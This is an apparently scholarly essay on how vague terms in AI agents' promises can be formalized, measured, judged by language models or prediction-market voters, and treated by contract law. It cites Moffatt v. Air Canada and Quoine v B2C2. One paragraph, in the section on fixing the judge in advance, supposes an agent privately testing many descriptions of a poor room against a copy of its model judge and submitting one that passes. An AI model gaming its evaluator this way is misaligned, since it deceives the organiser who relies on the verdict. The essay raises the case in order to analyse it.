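Legal scholars raised similar objections when smart contracts became popular. Karen Levy, in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (2017), argues that people use contracts to manage relationships as well as to secure performance. They include terms they know no court would enforce, keep others vague on purpose, and often choose not to enforce terms they could. A landlord may let a good tenant pay a week late, for instance, without wanting to change the lease. Code that automatically charges the late fee takes that choice away.

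Jeremy Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) argues that loose language and discretion in enforcement save money, because they let parties agree before they have worked everything out and adapt when conditions change. Supporters of smart contracts hoped to save the cost of interpreting loose language and going to court, but parties who write everything in code have to work it all out in advance and reprogram the contract whenever they turn out to be wrong.

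James Grimmelmann questions whether code is as exact as its supporters believe. In *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019), he argues that a program's meaning depends on the people who run the system agreeing on how to interpret the programming language. On a blockchain, they can change their minds. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a flaw in a smart contract to drain an investment fund called The DAO. Most Ethereum users then adopted new software that undid the transfers, while a minority kept using the old record.

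These objections differ in how far they apply to checkable terms. Levy's point about forbearance concerns code that enforces a contract by itself. A monitor that only reports a late payment leaves the creditor free to overlook it, although a permanent record of breaches may make that more awkward. The costs Sklaroff describes arise whenever parties have to be exact in advance, whether or not the code moves money. Grimmelmann is right that code rests on shared conventions, but a formula still has a practical advantage, because people disagree far less often about what `price ≤ 200` means than about what is reasonable.

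There is also a positive case for exactness, much of it from Hart, who thought no rule could settle everything. He observes that rules work well where one easily identified feature matters so much that few other circumstances would change people's view. They also work where the exact content matters little but everybody needs the same rule, as with driving on the left or the right. Much routine business is like this, and vagueness there mostly produces avoidable arguments. A bank that owes $200,000 every six months doesn't need a term that adapts to the situation, and it makes little difference whether a guest list is due at noon or at one, as long as the agent and the organiser have the same hour in mind.

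### Separating the exact questions from the open ones

A system could treat terms that suit formulas differently from terms that don't. Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose this for law in *Closing the Loop*, where they divide legal questions into two kinds and promise a different guarantee for each. A language model translates legal texts into an extended version of Catala, the language with rules and exceptions, and a small program checks the result.

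Some questions, such as when a deadline expires, leave no room for competing interpretations. Under German law, a one-month period starting from an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a weekend or holiday. For such questions, the software can prove that the answer follows from the formalized rules, but Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that it cannot prove that those rules match the law.

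For open-textured questions, the software guarantees only the structure of the argument. For example, American courts use a five-factor test to decide whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states. One factor is whether the activity is economic. The language model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason. The checker confirms that the argument covers all five factors in the right order and that the conclusion fits the answers, but it can't determine whether the activity is economic.

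The same approach would suit "reasonable price". A rule could require the agent to record the number of guests, three comparable quotes, when it began looking and why it accepted the price. A monitor could then reject a booking with a missing entry, while a person would judge whether the price was reasonable. An agent might still fill in every field and reach a bad conclusion, but the organiser would have something specific to dispute.

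Catala's error messages can help a drafter find missing and conflicting terms, but not vague ones. The program reports conflicts between exceptions and returns an "empty" result if no rule applies, which Heydari and Leowald read as a gap in the law. But it takes a vague term like "reasonable" as a yes-or-no input, so the vagueness triggers neither message.

Heydari and Leowald expect the open area to shrink as courts decide more cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty's view that each decision ranks the reasons on either side. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then decide the same way about a motorized scooter that poses the same danger and has the same use. An ambulance has an emergency function, which no earlier court has weighed, so the court is free to decide either way.

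In the constructed example, the organiser's verdict on offer D ranks scarcity above a high price, but it doesn't settle offer F, where the agent's own delay is a new reason. Her verdict on F would settle later cases of the same kind. A company that books rooms every day could build up a useful set of verdicts, but two agents that deal only once have no earlier cases to consult. New circumstances will also keep arising, as Waismann would expect. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested their system against others, so its practical value is unknown.

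### Measuring how unclear a term is

To decide which terms need more work, a drafter has to know where people would actually disagree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure this. They use "ambiguity" broadly, so that it includes vagueness. Raters read a policy and a set of concrete cases, and for each case they answer whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. "Permits" counts as 1, "prohibits" as 0, and a rater who answers no to both questions counts as 0.5. The score, called DELTA, is then:

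```
x̄                      = average judgement of all raters on a case
disagreement on a case  = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)
DELTA                   = average disagreement over all cases
```

Disagreement is 0 if all raters give the same definite answer and 1 if they split evenly. It is also 1 if every rater is undecided, because a term that no rater can apply is as unclear as one that splits them evenly.

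Suppose ten colleagues judge whether the prices in offers A to F are reasonable, and 10, 1, 9, 5, 3 and 2 of them say yes. The disagreement scores are 0, 0.36, 0.36, 1, 0.84 and 0.64, and the DELTA score of "reasonable price" is their average, 0.53. Offer D, the trade-fair booking, contributes most, so the drafter should discuss scarcity first. The $200 cap would score 0 because all ten colleagues would do the same arithmetic, even though the cap misjudges four of the six offers. The DELTA score measures only how much readers disagree about what a term requires, so a low score doesn't show that the term matches what the creditor wanted.

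Few drafters can recruit a panel for each clause, so Dong and colleagues also had language models invent the cases and play the raters. The model that writes the cases sees two alternative policies at a time and looks for situations that comply with one and violate the other. The researchers compared the results with human judgements of 20 university speech policies. For each policy, 30 American adults had applied it to 20 real campus controversies. The rank correlation was 0.48, which is moderate, and the comparison covered only one field. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. The researchers also built some policies that sounded clear but divided the simulated raters, and others that sounded ambiguous but produced agreement. The direct ratings put these policies in nearly the opposite order from DELTA. A drafter who wants a model's help should therefore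 ask it about specific cases rather than how ambiguous the wording is.

Other recent work that Dong and colleagues cite supports looking at how people or models apply a text. Different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. In prediction markets, where people bet on contracts about future events, scores on a clarity checklist helped predict which contracts would end in dispute. A disputed contract scored as less clear than an undisputed one in about three out of four comparisons. However, that checklist was specific to prediction markets, and nobody has yet shown that DELTA predicts disputes.

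Dong and colleagues also used the measure to test a common defence of vague language, that it helps people who disagree to reach a compromise. In four online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, they found no sign that more ambiguous statements won support from both opposing camps. In a separate experiment with small groups in Britain, fewer people agreed strongly with more ambiguous statements and more agreed mildly, while the number of opponents barely changed. Both results are correlations and rest on simulated raters. They also concern public debate, where nobody has to carry out what they agree to. Two parties to a contract can settle the meaning of a vague clause between themselves later, so vagueness may still help them to reach a deal.

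## Can a person or a model be appointed to decide the vague terms?

The parties to a promise can also keep a vague word and agree in advance who will apply it. For the room booking, a drafter could write the price condition in either of these ways:

```
replace the word:   price ≤ 200
appoint a judge:    verdict(judge, "Is this price reasonable?", evidence) = yes
```

A program can evaluate both lines. The cap tests the price itself, but the other line tests only whether the appointed judge answered yes, so the monitor reports the promise as kept even if the judge approves an absurd price. The model that rates hotels in the travel contract is this kind of judge.

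The simplest judge is the creditor, in this case the meeting's organiser. She knows her own taste and charges nothing, but she could reject a good room because she no longer wants the meeting. An outsider has less to gain but knows less about what the meeting needs. Whoever the judge is, the parties have to agree on the exact question, the evidence the judge will see and the time allowed for a verdict.

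### How prediction markets choose their judges

Prediction markets have tried this method on a large scale. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so each market needs a short written rule and somebody to apply it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how the two best-known markets do this.

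Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has its own staff compare the outcome with sources named in advance, such as official statistics, and a committee handles the ambiguous cases. Traders know who is responsible, but they have to trust a single company.

Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain system that puts an outcome to a vote only if somebody disputes it. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the proposal stands unless another user challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. Users challenge only about 1.5 per cent of proposals. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's digital token decide it within two to four days, and those with more tokens at stake have more votes. Voters who get the answer wrong lose some of their tokens, which gives them a reason to take care. But the vote determines the official answer, so the safest vote is the one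 a voter expects the others to cast.

An office could copy the part of this system that saves work. The agent would report that it had booked a suitable room, and the report would stand unless the organiser objected by the end of the day.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The rule did not define "suit", and it named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for settling the market.

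In late June, Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* lists some of the evidence for "Yes", including a New York Post headline and a post by an official Polymarket account that both called the outfit a suit. Other traders replied that it lacked a tie and that the pieces did not match. They also had a precedent from May, when UMA decided that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

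Some users first proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and the question went to a vote three times. Each time, between 92 and 95 per cent of the voting power went against "Yes", as Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records. The market closed at "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. More than half of that trading came in the last six days, when traders were mostly betting on how the voters would decide, because the period for wearing a suit had already ended.

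The token holders voted very consistently, both with one another and with the decision in May, but this did not satisfy traders who had read the rule and the newspaper coverage. The rule specified the evidence but not how to tell when press reports amount to a consensus, so the token holders had to decide that as well as what counts as a suit.

The margin is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it is measured in tokens rather than people, and a few large holders could produce the same result as thousands of small ones. The investment firm a16z crypto, which has a stake in Kalshi, objects that large UMA holders can vote on markets they have bet on, and says this undermines trust even if they vote fairly. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the suit vote.

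Other vague terms have caused similar trouble. Craig, a reporter for DL News, writes that a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to "Yes" in March 2025, although the two countries had no official agreement.

### Language models as market judges

A language model is a much cheaper judge. According to Kota, UMA's experimental bot resolves a question for about half a cent. Kota tested an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already closed. All three got the same rule and web sources, with the sources dated no later than the day after the market resolved. Each model returned a yes or no answer with a confidence level.

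Individually, the models matched Kalshi's official result on 81 to 82 per cent of the questions. Always answering "No" would have scored 59 per cent. A majority vote of the three reached 82.9 per cent, far less than it would have if their errors had been independent:

```
one model right:      p = 0.82
majority of 3 right:  p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.91
```

The models often failed on the same questions. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above a certain level during 2025. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "No" because they found no report of the rise. A monitor makes the same mistake if it treats a missing delivery record as proof that nothing arrived.

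Agreement between the models was still useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person:

| Answers from the three models | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

If the models decided only the questions in the top row, they would settle almost half of all the questions and get 12 wrong. Kota set the confidence threshold at the median of these same questions, so an operator would need to test it on new ones. Disagreement alone is not a sufficient warning sign, because the unanimous answers with lower confidence contained more errors (102) than the split votes (89).

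Kota also had the models read one another's arguments and answer again. The final accuracy was only 76.1 per cent, a drop of almost seven points, but the experiment is poor evidence that debate makes judges worse. The thesis attributes the drop to persuasive but wrong arguments, but the models changed only 88 answers after the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and that net loss is too small to explain it. Their unanimous answers were already less accurate before the debate (80 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the separate run), although the procedure up to that point was supposed to be identical.

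Most Kalshi questions depend on facts. Disputed markets are a closer match for terms like "suitable". Wen, Zhou and Huang collected 259 of them from Polymarket for *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). They asked five models for a verdict three times each, took the majority answer, and compared it with UMA's decision.

| Model | Matched UMA's decision | Same answer in all three runs |
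|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.4% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o with built-in search repeated its own answers much more reliably than the ordinary version but matched UMA less often, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that its answers are correct.

The high scores should be read with some caution. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that searched the web could have come across the result. The paper also doesn't report the share of these markets that resolved to "No", so it is unclear how well a judge that always answered "No" would have done. And a match with UMA means only that the model agreed with the token holders, which the traders who lost on the suit market would count as an error.

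Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time on a set in which half the markets had been disputed. So parties can't rely on a model to predict, from a first reading of a clause, whether they will need a judge.

### When the wording changes the verdict

Legal scholars have argued about model judges since Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed "generative interpretation", in which courts ask language models what a contract means. Arbel and Hoffman claim that models can estimate what the parties intended "cheaply and accurately".

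One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. The OpenAI model that Arbel and Hoffman used favoured the second date by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI had retired that model by the time Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein tried to repeat the test in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), and the replacement OpenAI recommended favoured the first date by more than 2 to 1.

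The replacement's answer also depended on the sentence it was completing. In "the ___ filing", it assigned "first" twice the probability of "second", but in "the date of the ___ filing", it assigned "second" five times the probability of "first". When the researchers offered the two dates as options A and B, it chose A almost regardless of which date was listed as A.

Informal wording had a similar effect when Grimmelmann and colleagues tested a question from an insurance case, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, had asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and then about the trampoline. The researchers ran both questions 1,000 times on an older OpenAI model. With the judge's wording, the model answered yes twice as often as no. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?" instead, it answered no six times as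 often as yes.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 138 invented insurance claims, each of which depended on the ordinary meaning of a word such as "accessory". The researchers put every claim to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others added a negative. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. The best model, GPT-4, was more consistent than that total suggests. It gave the same verdict in at least eight wordings for about half of the claims, and one wording, which asks whether the reader disagrees that somebody is not covered, is hard for people too.

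More than 1,300 American adults had already judged the claims, about 30 per claim. GPT-4 matched the majority on 83 per cent of the claims, with its most favourable wording and a cut-off chosen using the human answers. In one case, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

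All of these models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. The tests are still worth repeating before appointing a model. The parties can change the names, the order of the options and the phrasing, and see whether the verdict changes.

More recent models do well against human readers on a related task. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* describes the experiment behind *Generative Gap Filling*. He and Arbel hid a clause from each of three real contracts and asked people and models to choose the original from four options. Ordinary people were right about half the time and the models 88 per cent of the time. Lawyers usually did better than ordinary people, but on a contract for bottles they scored 37.5 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for ordinary people. Many of the lawyers had picked the usual arrangement in the industry, which these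 parties had not adopted.

The models rely on custom too. They got 68 per cent right without seeing the contract. In the paper's larger test, all six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each of those the parties had reversed a market norm. A model therefore judges ordinary deals better than unusual ones. An organiser who has an odd but sincere reason for wanting a windowless room should write it down.

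Two good models may also disagree because the rule leaves them free to. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy:

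```
P(y)          = share of judges who give verdict y
disagreement  = − Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)
```

The result is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two.

He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or reading it in light of its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, though some methods had little effect on some rules. Rewriting an unclear rule also helped. But a narrow and a broad reading can lead to opposite verdicts on the same conversation. For example, a narrow reading of "a suitable room" might mean one with enough chairs, while a broad reading might mean one in which the meeting can succeed. The choice of method is therefore a term of the deal, and a party that writes the judge's instructions can settle a dispute in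 its own favor in advance by choosing the method.

### Does it help to fix the judge in advance?

The usual reply to these findings is that the parties can settle in advance everything that might vary. In January 2026, a16z crypto published a proposal to lock a particular model and prompt into each prediction market when it opens, so that traders can inspect the judge before they bet. Hoffman suggests the same for contracts. Just as parties choose which country's law applies, they could add a "choice of model" clause naming the model whose interpretation counts.

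This makes a verdict predictable only if somebody can run the same judge again later. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* makes reproducibility a condition for using AI judges. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did with the one in the divorce example. The parties can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model and recording its hash, along with the prompt and settings. They also have to save the evidence, because a web search will return different pages next month.

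Hoffman expects parties to test the named model before they sign. The office and the organiser could give it the six constructed offers from the price example and see whether it approves the $300 room that the agent booked too late. If it does, the organiser can object before signing. But Hoffman sees a problem if one side dislikes the model's prediction and signs without mentioning it. Enforcing the verdict would then impose a term that this side had deliberately not accepted.

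Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt that fixing the set-up solves much. If small details of the prompt change the outcome, the parties have to agree on those details. Many of them matter only for a particular dispute, so the parties might as well negotiate that dispute directly. The parties also need a reason to choose one prompt over another, and getting the same answer every time isn't a sufficient reason. This objection is strongest for a single large contract. An office that books hundreds of rooms can test a prompt on many past bookings and compare the verdicts with its organisers' judgments, which gives it a reason to prefer that prompt.

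Earlier decisions can also guide the judge directly. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, had a model summarise how Chinese courts had applied 16 vague legal terms, including whether a place counts as a "dwelling" in the law on theft. Human reviewers rated the summaries slightly less accurate than legal experts' explanations, but about as good overall. Cases in which the term applied outnumbered those in which it didn't by more than ten to one, so the researchers balanced the examples by leaving out some of the cases in which it applied. An office's records could be skewed the other way if organisers write only to complain.

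A fixed judge also allows a kind of cheating that a human arbitrator does not. An agent that can run the same model with the same prompt can write fifty descriptions of a poor room, try each on its own copy of the judge, and submit one that passes. Recording the first official verdict, as the travel contract does, doesn't prevent this, because the agent's private tests aren't recorded. Keeping the prompt secret would make this cheating harder, but the honest party could then no longer test the judge before signing.

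The parties can reduce the problem by having the judge get evidence from sources other than the agent. The judge could get the floor plan from the venue and the prices from a booking site, though the venue also wants the sale. Public sources can be manipulated too. According to ForkLog's report on the a16z crypto proposal, fraudsters could pay to place a story in major media for the model to find, which would be expensive but feasible.

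| Judge | Time to a verdict | Cost | Consistency | Main risk of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator or staff committee | Days or longer if the case needs a hearing | A professional's time for each case | Better if the judges publish reasons and follow them | Bribery, or favouring a regular customer |
| Vote with money at stake | Two to four days at UMA, after a challenge | Deposits and many voters' time | Very high in the suit dispute | Large holders voting on their own bets |
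| Fixed model and prompt | Usually seconds or minutes | About half a cent for UMA's bot | High for identical input, lower if the wording changes | A party writing its evidence for the model |

Hiring an arbitrator for a room booking would cost more than the room. A model could sensibly decide at once, and either side would have a day to object. A colleague both sides trust would decide any objections. The colleague would see few cases, but an agent that had rehearsed its evidence to persuade the model would still risk having a person inspect the room.

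### Questions the judge settles silently

An appointed model may also answer a question that the parties did not know they had left open. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of a word's several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally settle the matter. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

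Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people settle ambiguous words all the time, and that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. But they see three differences when a model does it. One model may settle the same word for millions of users, people tend to take its confident prose as the final answer, and they usually have no identifiable author to question and no procedure for appeal. The paper is a conceptual analysis with examples, so it doesn't measure how often these differences cause harm.

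A contract that openly appoints a judge avoids part of the problem, since both parties have agreed to the delegation and can add an appeal. But they can agree to a judge without agreeing to its interpretation of a word. Suppose a model acting as judge approves a basement for thirty guests because the room has thirty chairs. The organiser sees only that the room is "suitable", not that the model treated this as meaning "big enough", and she may never consider whether her guests need daylight.

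The parties can require the judge to say how it interpreted the term, and allow it to answer "unclear". If it does answer "unclear", the monitor leaves the term open and the organiser decides. UMA's system already allows similar answers. Its voters could choose "unknown" in the last suit vote, and its bot can answer that it is too early to tell.

Comparing several models can miss an open question here, as it can with translations. One of Kota's markets was on whether the first budget bill of its kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The official answer was "Yes", but all three models answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, even though they put the likely cuts at about $825 billion.

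It may be more useful to ask the judge which other readings it considered and whether any would change the verdict. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that a model's explanation does not always match how it reached its answer, but the organiser can still read "big enough for thirty" and reply that she also wants windows.

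## Which version binds in law when the words and the code differ?

A monitor or an appointed judge may report that an agent kept its promise even though the English wording suggests it did not. If the parties can't settle the difference themselves, a court may have to choose between the English and the code, but it first has to decide whether the promise binds anyone.

### Who owes what an agent promised

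An AI agent is not a legal person and can't own money or be sued, so if its promise binds anyone, it binds the person or company behind it. Many promises have no legal force. English law requires an intention to create legal relations, which courts presume when parties make an express agreement in a commercial setting, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* explains. The office agent's promise to find a colleague a room would probably not meet this requirement, but the same words from a hotel's agent to a paying customer probably would.

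In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that almost every state has adopted. Under it, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle whether the words or the code bind the parties. Some states, including Arizona, Illinois and Tennessee, have provided that a contract does not lose legal effect merely because it is a smart contract, according to *UK Smart Contracts* (2022).

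In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The official guide published with it describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality" (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a state enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a separate Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

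Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who used the system to perform it. The guide lists facts that help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A hotel that rents an agent from a software company would normally be the user, even though the software company runs it. An unexpected result does not by itself change whose action it is, so if the hotel's agent offers a $200 room for $20, the offer is still the hotel's.

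Whether the hotel has to honour the offer is a separate question. Article 8, which states may leave out, stops the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

A customer who had just seen the room advertised at $200 probably could not hold the hotel to an offer of $20, but probably could hold it to an offer of $170, because hotels often give discounts.

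### A chatbot's wrong answer about refunds

A company may have to pay for what its software wrote even if nobody shows that the software made a contract. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

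The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not require the false statement to be a term of a contract. It did not treat the chatbot's answer as a conditional commitment, although the answer could be read as saying that if the customer applied in time, the airline would grant the lower fare. Moffatt had to show, and the tribunal found, that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss.

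Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The linked page was correct, but this did not help the airline because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another, or to check them against each other.

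Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract aim to put them where they would have been if the contract had been performed. Here both measures gave the same sum. The tribunal took the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, calculated that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 including taxes and charges, and awarded the $650.88 overpayment, plus interest and fees. In other cases the legal ground will matter. If an agent promises a bonus as part of a paid deal and the customer does nothing differently because of it, a misrepresentation claim would fail for lack of reliance, but a contract claim could succeed.

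Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the published conditions of carriage, but did not give the tribunal the relevant text. The decision therefore leaves open what would happen if a company proved that its written terms took precedence over its chatbot's answers. It also carries limited weight as a precedent. In a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

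### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Mistakes are harder to deal with when both sides use software, because there may be no person who knows about the deal until it is done. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered such a case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so the program lost access to outside prices and the supply of offers shrank. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

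That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it as a fallback for when the exchange had too few offers for the software to calculate a normal price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible.

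Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the contract gave it no such right. Quoine also argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, meaning that one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

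The majority looked for this knowledge in the programmer. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so Boonen had fixed its response to an empty market when he wrote it. The majority also considered anything that he or whoever ran the software learned between the programming and the trades, because otherwise a trader who discovered an error could leave the program running to profit from it. The court asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he set the price, that only a mistaken party would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority agreed with the trial judge that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed.

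The majority also thought that the two customers' mistake did not release them from the contract. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the price was the one the two programs had agreed. The distinction between a mistaken assumption and a mistake about the terms goes back to an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. A buyer who is wrong about the age of the oats is bound even if the seller notices the error, but he may escape the contract if he thinks the seller has promised old oats and the seller knows he thinks so.

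Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and he considered the answer obvious, as Boonen's email showed. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority's rule lets traders rely on completed deals and gives exchanges a reason to write clear cancellation terms. Lord Mance's rule would have prevented B2C2 from receiving a windfall worth perhaps millions of dollars.

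For AI agents, Lord Mance's test has a practical advantage. Nobody decides in advance how a language model will answer a particular offer, so a search for the programmer's knowledge may find nothing relevant. The trial judge expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could look at the operator's instructions and what the operator learned while the agent was running, but it could apply Lord Mance's test even if these revealed nothing. Under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, it also matters what the other party should have known. The article doesn't explain how to determine this when only software represents that party, because UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind and left the matter to judges.

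### How an English court would read code

*Moffatt* and *Quoine* concern what software wrote or did. A court may also have to interpret code that is itself part of the agreement. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, studied this in 2021 and concluded that existing contract law could cope without new legislation. Arya (2021), in *Law Commission’s Work on Smart Legal Contracts*, sets out the three forms that the Commission distinguished:

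| Form | Where the duties are written | What a dispute is likely to be about |
|---|---|---|
| Prose performed by code | In ordinary language | Whether the code performed the duties correctly |
| Hybrid | Some in ordinary language, some in code | Which version governs where they overlap |
| Code only | In the program | Whether a contract exists and what the code means |

English courts interpret a contract by asking what its language would have meant to a reasonable person with the background knowledge that both parties had. Like Singh's public account of commitments, this test doesn't depend on what either party privately intended. Code needs interpreting too, even though a computer just executes it, because if its meaning were whatever it did, no party could ever complain that it had malfunctioned.

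The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) proposes asking what a reasonable person who knows the programming language would think the code instructs the computer to do. In its example, a program is supposed to transfer 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week. After an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language, it transfers only five in the third week. A "reasonable coder" could read the source code and conclude that it called for 10, which would support Alice's claim for the other five. If the code meant whatever it did, Bob would owe nothing more.

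An expert would explain how the instructions work together and what they appear to require, and the court would decide their legal effect. The Law Commission accepts that if the parties put their terms in machine code that even experts can't read, the code can mean only what it does when it runs. It suggests that parties state that their terms are in the source code.

Under the reasoning of a 2021 UK Supreme Court tax case, an agent's promise in a chat keeps its ordinary English meaning even if software immediately parses it into a formula. The British revenue authority had argued that the court should read a man's tax return box by box, without his written explanation, because a computer had processed it first. The court rejected this and held that an English document does not change its meaning because a machine reads it. It made an exception for documents in computer language.

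### When the formula has the wrong word

The following example is constructed. A venue's AI agent agrees the terms of a $600 deposit with a company's agent:

> "We'll refund the deposit if you cancel by Wednesday noon or if we let the room to someone else."

A language model turns this into a formal term, and makes one of the errors that such translations are prone to:

```
chat:      refund 600 if (cancelled by Wed 12:00) or relet
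formula:   refund 600 if (cancelled by Wed 12:00) and relet
```

Both agents accept the formula without noticing the change. The company cancels on Tuesday and the room stays empty. Under the terms agreed in the chat, the company should get $600 back, but the program refunds nothing.

The Law Commission's "reasonable coder" test reveals differences between what code appears to require and what it does. It doesn't settle this dispute, because the source code calls for "and" and the program did exactly that. The difference here is between the code and the chat, so the result depends on what the parties agreed about the two versions.

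| What the parties agreed | Likely result in English law |
|---|---|
| The words prevail | The venue owes $600 and has to pay it some other way |
| The code prevails | The venue owes nothing, unless a court corrects the formula |
| The code only performs or checks the agreement | The venue owes $600, because the formula contains no terms of its own |
| Nothing | A court has to work out which version records the deal, and the result is uncertain |

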